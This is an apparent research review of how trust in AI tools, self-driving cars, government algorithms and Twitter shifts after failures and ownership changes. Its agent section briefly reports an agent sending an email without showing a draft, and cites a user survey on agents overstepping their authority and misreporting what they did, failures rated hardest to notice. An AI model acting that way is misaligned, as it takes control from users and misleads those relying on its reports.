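Dreyfuss and Raux looked for this pattern with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and it was about as accurate on problems that most people failed as on those that most people solved. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. That version is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't present its results as a general description of AI, but the experiment does establish that people expected ChatGPT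 to do worse on problems that humans find harder, which it didn't.

Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one further problem, and revised their prediction for a different, hard one. Based on the rates Dreyfuss and Raux estimate, failing an easy problem lowered predictions by only about 5 points more than failing a hard one, compared with about 11 points for human test-takers. The difference was larger when ChatGPT succeeded, as solving a hard problem raised predictions by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. So people did apply human standards to the AI.

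In theory, a user who thinks of ability as a single quantity will also delegate all or nothing, because if the AI does better than people at one kind of task, the user concludes that it is more able overall and hands over everything. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants delegate 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and see each result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones.

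When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants gave it every problem and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% gave it every problem and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people. In a larger, earlier round, the researchers also found that fewer participants gave the black box every problem, but they did not find that more made the best choice. They therefore repeated the experiment and told participants which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level.

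For these problems, giving everything to people would have been much worse than giving everything to the AI. On average, the best choice yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20, giving everything to the AI yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1.

### A parenting chatbot that misunderstands

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether the kind of failure affects what people do, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked, so its typical failure is a good answer to the wrong question. They showed each of 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones.

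Half the participants saw misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable, and half saw less reasonable ones. For example, if a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, a reasonable misunderstanding is advice on where to install the seat, and an unreasonable one is advice on brands of baby food. Parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

Trust in the chatbot fell after both kinds of failure, but the fall was 75% larger after the unreasonable ones. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey's link was the choice of 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) asked Dewey a question. Because these numbers are so small, the difference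 in actual use is much less certain than the difference in trust. Every participant saw two failures, so the experiment can't measure how much failing at all reduced the use of Dewey.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people who gave up on Dewey after an odd mistake misjudged it, because most of its answers were very useful. That is good evidence that these people turned down a helpful tool, but some of their extra distrust could be reasonable. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may well have a worse matching system than one that stays on the subject, and the experiment did not compare chatbots to test this.

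### How far one answer reaches

While the maths experiment concerned a single subject, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied inferences across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change their estimate. When the pairs of questions were chosen at random, most people didn't change it. To collect enough cases where people did, the researchers trained a program to pick pairs likely to prompt a change, and collected 18,972 responses.

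This result supports the smaller estimates from Biswas and colleagues' experiment. If one answer usually doesn't affect beliefs about an unrelated question, a single bad travel plan is unlikely to reduce trust in grammar advice much. But an error in one kind of maths could easily affect trust in another.

People can still go wrong when they infer from one task how well a model will do a related one. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is more capable. But a user who sees that the first can only do arithmetic will use it only for that, and every answer will be correct. A user who sees the second solve an advanced problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if they ask about each equally often, a third of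 the answers will be wrong. Vafa and colleagues also studied real models, and found that people became overconfident in the largest ones after brief interactions. When mistakes mattered a lot, these more capable models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on how much failures on easy tasks matter once people have seen several results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

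Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. There were hints that difficulty mattered in other ways. Errors on easy diagrams did more to lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, and among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams led to lower bids than five on hard ones.

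The two experiments are less at odds than they appear. If failing at an easy task lowers expected success by 5 percentage points, as it did with the maths problems, it should lower a bid for a 50-cent reward by about 2.5 cents. The margin of error in the diagram experiment runs from a gap of about 3 cents to a small gap in the opposite direction, so it doesn't rule out an effect of that size. Anthis and colleagues also gave participants a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, so participants had less need to guess its ability from a single mistake.

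The bids are also consistent with participants updating their beliefs slowly. Someone who judged only by the ten demonstrations would value the chance at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a fall of 20 cents, but actual bids fell by 6 cents. Part of this gap is sensible, because ten examples shouldn't override everything a person already believed about AI, and because success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions.

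### Trust in an agent that acts

Because AI agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, users have another reason to trust one product more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated their trust in it after each of five tasks. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.10 after the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 after each of the other four tasks, which included finding a deadline in a folder and comparing internship offers.

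The email was also the task on which students most wanted the agent to ask before acting (4.65 out of 5, compared with less than 3 for every other task). The agent had sent it without showing them a draft. Pochampally and colleagues coined the term "delegation regret" for the students' reaction, meaning discomfort that the agent acted without authority even though it did the job well. But the students' task was to have the agent draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling it to do so. The students also rated the email as the agent's least successful work, so doubts about its competence may explain part of the low trust.

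Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust by task rather than holding one level of trust in the agent. The order of the tasks offers some further support for this. Every student did the email task second, and average trust fell from 3.90 before it to 3.10, then rose to 3.95 on the next task. If the surprise of the email damaged trust in the agent's other abilities, the damage was too small to show in these averages. But the study had no group that skipped the email task, so trust in the later tasks might have been higher without it.

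They also suggest that their results could fit with those of Biswas and colleagues if beliefs about an agent's competence carry over between tasks, while the wish to approve its actions depends on the task. This is plausible, and it would mean that people who have seen an agent search files well would usually still want to approve its emails before it sends them.

All of these experiments made failures easy to see, but someone who hands an agent a long job may not notice them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents depart from what people want, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. The failures that users rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users may therefore keep trusting an agent for some time after its worst mistakes. Some users respond by supervising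 most of an agent's actions. One Reddit user paraphrased in the paper does this even though it takes far longer than doing the work alone, and so relies on the agent without trusting it much.

### Small changes in belief, large changes in use

People who update their beliefs slowly can still sharply reduce their use of a tool after a single error, as in the experiments, partly because beliefs change by degrees while the decision to use a tool is often yes or no. Suppose the user who rates a tool at 80% rates their own chance of getting the answer right at 78%. If they update at half the Bayesian rate, one wrong answer lowers their rating of the tool to about 76%. They have underreacted to the error, but they now rate the tool below themselves, so they stop delegating.

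Slow updating then delays the user's return to the tool. At the same half rate, one right answer brings the user's estimate of the tool back to 77.5%, and it takes a second to raise it above 78%. Unlike a real user who has stopped asking the tool, Biswas and colleagues' participants could keep learning about the AI, because they saw its answers even when they had chosen to answer themselves.

The experiments also differed in how much people could learn from a single error. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, an answer was either right or wrong, and wrong answers were common. The studies that found large drops in reliance on advice used an adviser that had been accurate and then made a wildly wrong estimate. Such an error is more informative than a near miss, but a rule that only counts right and wrong answers treats them the same. People who react strongly to it may be overreacting, or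 they may have good reason to think that something in the tool has broken.

Finally, the half-rate estimate combines responses to right and wrong answers. People could update at nearly the full Bayesian rate after errors and much more slowly after correct answers, and the combined figure would still be about half. If so, a tool that lost a user's trust through a few early errors would need a long run of correct answers to regain it.

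## Trust before and after real accidents

Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence on how real failures affect trust. Their worst accidents have exact dates and reach the national news, and pollsters were already asking about the technology before a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian. Few respondents have ridden in a driverless car, so they resemble the readers who judged Kentucky's benefits algorithm more than a user who catches a chatbot in a mistake.

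### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of US adults that had started about two weeks earlier. It was designed to study how vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, saw automated vehicles. The survey stayed open until April 30, and 1,409 people responded.

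The survey measured general impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety, and all four fell significantly after the crash. General impression, trust and acceptance were back at their earlier levels about a month later. Perceived safety was still lower when the survey closed, six weeks after the crash.

Unlike Longoni and colleagues' studies, this natural experiment includes answers given before the accidents, which is a major advantage. People who answered in early March could not have known the accidents would happen, and nobody had to remember what they used to think.

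The survey is weaker evidence about what caused the fall. Uber's crash was national news, so there was no unexposed group to compare with. The day before the crash, the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data broke, which may have lowered trust in technology companies generally. Five days after the crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed and killed its driver. The timing makes Uber's crash the most likely cause of the initial drop, but the survey can't separate its effect from that of Tesla's crash over the following month.

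The recovery is also less certain than the drop. Different people answered on different dates, so the average could have recovered because later respondents were already keener on the technology. Tapiro and colleagues took account of age, gender, education, place of residence and main means of transport, which only partly solves this problem. If answers arrived at an even rate, about 350 people responded in the two weeks before the crash and another 350 in the last two weeks of April. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a smaller lasting loss of trust could easily have looked like a full recovery.

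If the pattern is real, people went back to trusting the technology while still thinking it less safe. Han and Ko's investors regained trust after another round of good advice, but the public in April 2018 had received no comparable good news about self-driving cars. Their trust probably recovered because the shock faded, since the evidence was as strong in April as in March. There is roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, and self-driving test cars had covered only a small fraction of that distance, so one death was a good reason to think them less safe than before. The lasting fall in perceived safety is therefore easier to defend, by the standard of calibrated trust, than the quick recovery in trust.

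The questions were about automated vehicles in general, but the car was Uber's, so the drop in trust is carry-over from one company's car to a whole technology. The size of the drop can't be compared with the benchmark, because it is not known how much trust people lost in Uber's cars specifically.

### Tweets after the crash

In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) collected over 1.7 million tweets containing any of five keywords from the 15 days before and after the Uber and Tesla crashes. They used software to score the tweets' tone. Among tweets about "self-driving/autonomous" technology, the negative share rose from 14% to 46%. Among tweets about Uber, it rose from 19% to 30%, and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

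After an Uber car killed someone, the score for tweets about self-driving cars fell almost three times as much as the score for tweets about Uber. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because people tweet about Uber mainly because they use it to get around. A complaint about a late driver counts the same before and after the crash, and such tweets dilute the crash's effect on Uber's score. Far fewer people had an everyday reason to tweet about self-driving cars, so news of the crash could dominate that topic.

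A more basic problem is that a negative tweet does not necessarily express distrust. "Self-driving car kills woman in Arizona" has a negative tone, whatever the person posting it thinks of the technology. Suppose 14 of 100 tweets about self-driving cars were negative before the crash. If the same 100 tweets had appeared afterwards, along with 59 negative news reports, the negative share would have risen to 46% without anyone changing their mind. The study is good evidence that the crashes changed what people were reading about self-driving cars, but poor evidence of how much trust they lost. Its 15-day window is also too short to show a recovery that took a month.

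### Fear of riding since 2017

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has repeatedly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, surveying a new sample each time.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | −15 |
| April 2018, after the Uber and Tesla deaths | 73% | +10 |
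| 2019 | 71% | −2 |
| 2022 | 55% | −16 |
| 2023 | 68% | +13 |
| 2024, after an accident involving the robotaxi company Cruise | 66% | −2 |
| 2025 | 61% | −5 |

The first three figures come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), and the 2019 figure comes from *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives the figures for 2022 to 2024, and the radio station KQAK reported the 2025 figure.

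The 10-point rise in April 2018 is probably more than sampling error. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, the 2025 poll reached 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, which implies a margin of about 6 points for the difference between two polls of that size. But the table shows three larger changes. Two were falls in fear, and the third, the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023, came before Cruise's accident. If fear can move that far without a famous crash, some of the 2018 rise may have had other causes. December's 63% could also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the rise that followed.

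Claims Journal (2018) reports that fear rose most among adults aged 20 to 37, to 64%, which was still below the average for all drivers. Tapiro and colleagues also found younger people more positive on average, so they may have had more confidence to lose.

AAA's surveys seem to contradict Tapiro and colleagues on how long the damage lasted. Tapiro and colleagues found that trust had recovered within about a month, but AAA found fear almost as high in 2019 as in April 2018. The findings may be compatible, because being "afraid to ride" may be closer to perceived safety, which did not recover in Tapiro and colleagues' study, than to general trust. People can also fear self-driving cars and still expect them to become common. In AAA's 2019 survey, 55% thought that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, but only 19% would be comfortable putting family members in one (Insurance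 Journal, 2019).

In AAA's more recent surveys, many drivers have been undecided. In 2025, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* notes that the share who would trust the car was up from 9% a year earlier. It had been 15% in 2022, however. Reported fear can therefore fall while very few people say they trust the car.

The kind of accident may matter as much as whether someone died. In a commentary just after the Tempe crash, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2018) observed that a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 had not dramatically shifted attitudes. It suggested that Uber's might, because few people use Autopilot but "almost everyone is a pedestrian". Elaine Herzberg, unlike the Tesla driver, had not chosen to use the technology. The Center also pointed to Uber's earlier refusal to comply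 with California's rules for automated vehicles, after which the state revoked its cars' registrations and the company moved them to Arizona. To anyone who knew that history, the crash was evidence about Uber's integrity as well as its competence, and the evidence about its integrity gave little reason to doubt other companies.

### Did Cruise's accident hurt Waymo?

By 2023, two companies were running driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her along the road during another manoeuvre. When Cruise described the accident, it did not volunteer that its car had dragged her. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce.

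Cruise's software drove on with a person trapped under the car, a weakness that a rival's software might share. People at Cruise also decided to keep quiet, but that decision should have had almost no effect on trust in Waymo's cars.

Axios' *Robotaxi hopefuls work to overcome their rivals' sins* (2024) reports that the accident shook public confidence and that competitors' mistakes were making trust harder to earn. The polls don't clearly support this. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 68% of drivers in AAA's 2023 survey, taken before the accident, were afraid of self-driving cars. In 2024, after the accident, 66% were. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so fear could have risen by as much as 4 points, but a lasting rise like the one in 2018 is unlikely. A yearly poll could also have missed a drop in trust that ended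 within a month, as the one after Tempe did.

The market researcher JD Power surveyed people who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one, both before and after Cruise's accident. In July 2023, it questioned 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco. In 2024, it added Dallas, Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so a change in the overall averages might only reflect the change of cities. Within the 2024 study, confidence was 34% among people in robotaxi cities who had not taken a ride, compared with 20% among people in the general population without such experience. Living near robotaxis evidently did not leave people more wary than the rest of the country, even after the accident, although companies may have picked cities where people were already receptive.

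These figures are about self-driving cars in general, and trust in Waymo could have changed differently. A reporter interviewed by KQED said that analysts now saw Waymo as "the top dog", though they had once regarded Waymo and Cruise as near equals. Waymo began its driverless taxi service in Los Angeles in March 2024 and announced the same for Austin. This growth doesn't show that trust in Waymo survived intact. San Francisco residents who wanted a driverless ride after Cruise suspended its service had to take a Waymo, so the company could have gained passengers while losing trust. Measuring the change in trust would take a panel survey with questions about each company by name, conducted before and after October 2023.

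Cruise may also have had little trust to lose. Stanford CIS (2024) objected when the company spoke of "rebuilding" public trust, because the word implies that the public had trusted Cruise and confuses being trusted with being trustworthy. AAA's figures support the objection, at least nationally, since two-thirds of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars before the accident. Many had probably never heard of Cruise. An accident can't lower trust much when it is already near the bottom of the scale, so unchanged poll results do not prove that people had judged each company separately.

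### Waymo's record and its reputation in 2026

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis of federal crash data from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The comparison is limited because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo's cars did not use highways in the period studied. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing, its cars crashed slightly more often than people did. A careful driver there could reasonably prefer their own driving. But Waymo's overall safety advantage is large, and very few Americans believe in it. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adults, 65% said a car driven by an average person was currently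 safer to ride in, and 7% said a driverless car was.

Some of this disagreement may come from the question's wording, since "a driverless car" covers every company's cars and Waymo's safety record doesn't guarantee that the others are as safe. But naming Waymo doesn't seem to raise trust much. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents. Only 9% rated autonomous vehicles "such as Waymo" as safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport, even though Los Angeles was among the cities where Waymo's lower crash rate held. The researchers say residents may distrust Waymo's technology or worry about how other drivers react to it.

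Of the same residents, 23% rated driverless taxis as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%.

One reason for the mismatch with the crash data is surely that crashes make the news and uneventful journeys don't, so people don't read about the 139 crashes that Waymo's cars did not have. People who have ridden in a driverless car have seen such journeys for themselves, and they are much more comfortable with the idea. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Overall, 71% would be uncomfortable. The gap between riders and non-riders overstates the effect of a ride, because nervous people are less likely to book one. Kothari,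 in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reports that acceptance is also higher in cities where Waymo operates, a comparison that is a little less affected by who chooses to ride.

Too few people have ridden in a driverless car for their experience to move national averages of trust much, and pollsters disagree on how many have. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 10% of adults told Gallup in October 2025 that they had. Pew found 5% four months later, and Batur and Pendyala found about 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults. The share of people who have ever done something can hardly halve in four months, so these differences must come from the samples or the questions. A five-point difference between two pollsters' measures of trust should therefore not count as a change in trust either.

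Comparisons within one pollster's series are more reliable than comparisons between pollsters. Gallup found that the share of respondents who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in 2025, while the share who would own or lease a driverless car stayed at 19%. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) finds that awareness is growing without a matching rise in confidence.

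YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found a sharper split between attitude and intention. During 2026, Americans' impressions of Waymo worsened while more of them would consider using it. Both can happen when more people hear of the company as it expands. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 20 begin the year with a good impression of Waymo, 10 with a bad one and the rest with none, and that those numbers later become 25 good and 25 bad. The net impression has fallen from +10 to zero, even though nobody who liked Waymo has stopped liking it. If the people who like Waymo are the ones who would ride, the number of potential customers has grown by a quarter. Some people may also have lost trust, since Waymo had to recall almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones.

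People may also want a ride for reasons unrelated to safety. In YouGov's May poll, 32% said they definitely or probably would want to ride in a driverless car. Only 7% thought it the safer choice, so at least a quarter of adults wanted a ride without thinking it safer. When asked about the advantages of driverless taxis, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% chose availability at all hours, and only 17% chose fewer accidents.

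Doubts about self-driving cars do not seem to have spread to automated trains. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a separate yearly survey of licensed drivers who know at least a little about vehicle automation. Over that period, their comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell, while their comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose. If robotaxi accidents had damaged trust in automation as a whole, comfort with trains should have fallen too, unless something else was raising it. Trains run on tracks and don't have to avoid pedestrians at crossroads, so people have good reason not to judge them by robotaxis.

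### Failed government algorithms

Government algorithms have harmed far more people than robotaxis have, but their effects on trust are harder to study as natural experiments. In the second half of the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme divided people's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported no income. The government demanded that many people repay debts they did not owe.

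In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with the help of a risk model that counted foreign nationality as a warning sign. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. In England, the exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades when the 2020 exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The model lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned the results four days after students received them.

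Only the English case can be dated as precisely as the Tempe crash. A survey already running in August 2020 could have used Tapiro and colleagues' design, though the pandemic was also changing how people felt about the government. Robodebt and the Dutch affair came to light over years, and those affected knew long before everyone else, so no single day separates "before" from "after".

Researchers would also need to ask separately about trust in the algorithm, the agency and the government. Robodebt's central error was a calculation that officials had chosen and kept defending, so an Australian who learned of it might lose all trust in the welfare agency without losing any in software. Records of use would reveal little about trust, because people who need benefits can't claim them elsewhere. The English case offers a comparison group, which the Tempe crash lacked. The model lowered some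 students' grades and left others' unchanged, so a survey of that year's school leavers could compare students whose teachers had proposed the same grades, and test whether those whose grades were lowered became more suspicious of other algorithms than the rest.

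## Trust in Twitter after it was sold to Elon Musk

A product can gain or lose trust just because its owner changes. The best-documented case is Twitter, which Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, bought for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed X. Twitter is a social network rather than an AI tool, although software chooses much of what its users see. Pollsters began asking Americans about it before Musk made his offer, and researchers could collect posts in bulk until the company cut off their access in 2023.

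The takeover took most of a year, and the order of events helps show what people were reacting to. Serlin and Yorgason's *Buying Followers* (2026) and Morning Consult's *Twitter Is Gaining Trust With Republicans, but Losing It With Democrats* (2023) give most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Musk buys Twitter shares without announcing it |
| April 2022 | Musk reveals that he owns 9% of the company and offers to buy the rest; the board accepts |
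| May 2022 | Musk promises to lift Twitter's ban on Donald Trump, and says he will vote Republican |
| October 27, 2022 | The sale closes; Musk fires the top executives and then half the staff |
| November 19, 2022 | Musk restores Trump's account |
| December 2022 | Musk suspends several journalists who had criticised him |
| 2023 | Twitter changes its feed to show more posts from Musk and from accounts that users don't follow |

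### Two parties change places

*Twitter, Social Media, and Elon Musk* (2023), by the university group CHIP50 (whose surveys were then called the COVID States Project), reports a survey of 24,948 adults across all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The researchers compared answers from October 2022, just before the sale, with answers from the following December and January. Before the sale, Democrats were 15 percentage points more likely than Republicans to trust Twitter "to do what is right", a question that comes close to measuring integrity trust. After the sale, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to trust it, at 34%.

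Morning Consult polled adults every day from December 2021 to April 2023, which shows how the gap closed.

| Share of US adults who trust Twitter | December 2021 | November 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 27% | 34% |
| Republicans | 25% | 30% | 35% |

The two pollsters agree closely on the size of the original gap and on where it ended. This is reassuring because both surveyed adults in general, including people who had quit Twitter.

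Trust fell 7 points among Democrats and rose 10 points among Republicans. If the parties were equally large, average trust across them would have gone from 33% to 34.5%, and that average alone would suggest that the sale had made almost no difference. The simple model of a sale allows for such opposite changes because the two parties had opposite opinions of the buyer.

Democrats also regained half of their lost trust within five months. This probably overstates the recovery a little, because 27% was the lowest reading in the period, and the lowest of many readings tends to be low partly by chance. But a partial rebound fits what happened after the Tempe crash, when the initial effect was larger than the lasting one.

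In April 2022, Musk had written that Twitter needed to be "politically neutral" to keep the public's trust, which he took to mean upsetting the far right and the far left equally (UnHerd, 2024). Republicans and Democrats had equal trust in Twitter, at 34%, because the survey was taken when Republicans' trust was rising and Democrats' had fallen, not because Twitter had met his standard. Neither party was coming to see Twitter as fair. Republicans now saw less bias against conservatives, while Democrats saw more bias against liberals, and both thought other social media platforms were more neutral.

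### Musk himself, or what he did with Twitter?

People's trust in Twitter might have changed because they liked or disliked Musk, or because of what he did with the platform. The months between his offer and the sale should help separate these explanations, because people knew who the buyer was but he could not yet change the rules.

More than a third of the fall in Democrats' favourable opinions of Twitter happened before the public knew Musk was involved. The share with a favourable opinion fell from 47% in December 2021 to 42% in February 2022, and bottomed out at 33% in November. Morning Consult traces the change back to February, "after Musk began buying up shares", but Musk didn't reveal his stake until April. Almost nobody could have been reacting to it in February, so something else must have caused the drop by then.

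Republicans seem to have warmed to Twitter only once Musk took control. Their favourable opinions of it rose by 7 points between October and December 2022, compared with 6 points over the whole period from December 2021 to April 2023. His offer to buy the company in April 2022 evidently did little to raise their opinion, or the effect had worn off by October.

In *Elon Musk's Twitter Takeover*, Safak and Sridhar (2022) counted the followers of politicians' accounts on the day the board accepted Musk's offer and again on November 4, a week after the sale. Republicans' followers rose 12%, from 48.5 million to 54.3 million, while Democrats' rose 3%, from 54.2 million to 55.8 million. Most of that period came before Musk could change anything, so the prospect of a new owner may have been enough to bring conservatives to the site. The evidence for this is weak, because congressional elections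 were four days away at the second count, one person can follow dozens of politicians, and Safak and Sridhar themselves can't rule out a change in how Twitter recommended accounts.

The most precise evidence on timing comes from academics' accounts. *The Vibes Are Off* (Bisbee and Munger, 2024) tracked about 15,700 accounts belonging to American economists, political scientists, sociologists and psychologists. To date the drop in their activity, the study assumed one level of activity before an unknown date and another after it, then searched for the date that best fit the data. In 71.5% of repeated random samples of 5,000 accounts, that date was November 18, three weeks after Musk took over the company and the day before he announced Trump's return, which he had put to a poll of users.

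This is decent evidence that many academics tolerated the new owner until he made a decision they objected to. Bisbee and Munger also checked that the drop wasn't just the usual winter lull by comparing each account's activity with the same week a year earlier. But the method produces a single date even when the decline is spread over several weeks. Many of Twitter's remaining staff also resigned that week, and many users expected the site to stop working. An academic who posted less may have been protesting about Trump or moving away from a site that seemed about to break.

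People can also post less for reasons other than lower trust. Accounts with the original blue tick, which Twitter gave to notable people, cut back on original posts and quote tweets significantly more than other accounts did. The difference was not significant for replies or retweets. Bisbee and Munger suggest that prominent academics worried about seeming to endorse the platform. If so, some of the drop reflects concern about what their colleagues would think.

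Academics were not typical users either. *The "Non-Musk Effect" at Twitter* (2023) tracked self-declared entrepreneurs in seven English-speaking countries for 71 weeks and found that fewer than 4% changed how often they tweeted in reaction to news of the acquisition. But more than half of the entrepreneurs mainly used Twitter to read, so how often they tweeted is weak evidence of what they thought of Musk.

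### How much weight people gave the owner

The COVID States survey makes it possible to put a rough number on the weight of the old record, k in the benchmark for a change of owner. In the second round, 53% of Republicans trusted Musk to do what is right, compared with 24% of Democrats. Twitter's old record had given Democrats 15 points more trust than Republicans, and Musk's reputation gave Republicans 29 points more than Democrats. For the two to cancel out, as they did:

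k × 15 = (1 − k) × 29

so k = 29 ÷ 44, or about 0.66

By this estimate, people gave two-thirds of the weight to what they already thought of Twitter and one-third to what they thought of Musk. With those weights, Morning Consult's starting figures give a predicted trust of about 35% among Democrats and 34% to 35% among Republicans. The actual figures in April 2023 were 34% and 35%.

The close fit is only weak evidence for the formula, because the formula describes one person's expectations, while these figures are shares of a population from two surveys with different questions. Respondents also gave their views of Musk after he had run Twitter for two months, so those views already included opinions of what he had done there. The figures do show that people did not simply replace their view of the platform with their view of its owner. Republicans were still 19 points less likely to trust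 Twitter than to trust Musk, and Democrats were 10 points more likely to.

### The product did change

Some of the loss of trust was a response to real changes in the platform. In *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) found that hate speech increased after the purchase, although Musk had said in November that people were seeing less of it. Scores for how much accounts resembled bots also rose, even though one of Musk's stated aims was to get rid of bots.

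In *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022), Barrie found that retweets of posts by contentious accounts rose by 70% after the acquisition and likes rose by 14%. Traffic rose generally, and a set of comparison accounts received 28% more retweets and 4% more likes. Relative to those accounts, retweets of the contentious accounts rose by about a third and likes by about a tenth.

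*Declining information quality under new platform governance* (Özturan, Quintana-Mathé and colleagues, 2025) measured the reliability of the news sites that users linked to. It used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100 on journalistic standards. One dataset covered a fixed group of 1.6 million American users matched to voter records, and the other was a random tenth of all tweets worldwide.

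| Average reliability of shared news sites | American users | All tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly change before the sale | +0.34 | +0.08 |
| Immediate change at the sale | −1.45 | −1.39 |
| Monthly change after the sale | −0.37 | −0.27 |

The reversal at the sale is clear in both datasets, and Özturan and colleagues found no significant effect when they tested false sale dates one, two or three months earlier. But the reversal was small. In the six months between the sale and the end of the data in April 2023, the fitted score for American users fell to about 84, roughly its level in January 2022, before ten months of improvement. For all tweets, the score ended about 2 points below its January 2022 level. Around nine in ten links still went to sites that NewsGuard considers reliable.

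American users shared 28% fewer links to reliable sites than before and 23% fewer links to unreliable ones, so the decline among them didn't come from an increase in bad links. Worldwide, links to reliable sites fell by 17% while links to unreliable ones held steady. One possible reason, which Özturan and colleagues mention but did not test, is that people who used to share good sources left or went quiet. If so, the reaction to the new owner made the product worse for everyone who stayed.

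An ordinary user could hardly have noticed a change of a few points in the average reliability of links. Hate speech, restored accounts and news coverage of the changes were easier to notice and are more likely to have affected trust. Falling reliability also can't explain why Republicans trusted Twitter more, since they were using the same platform.

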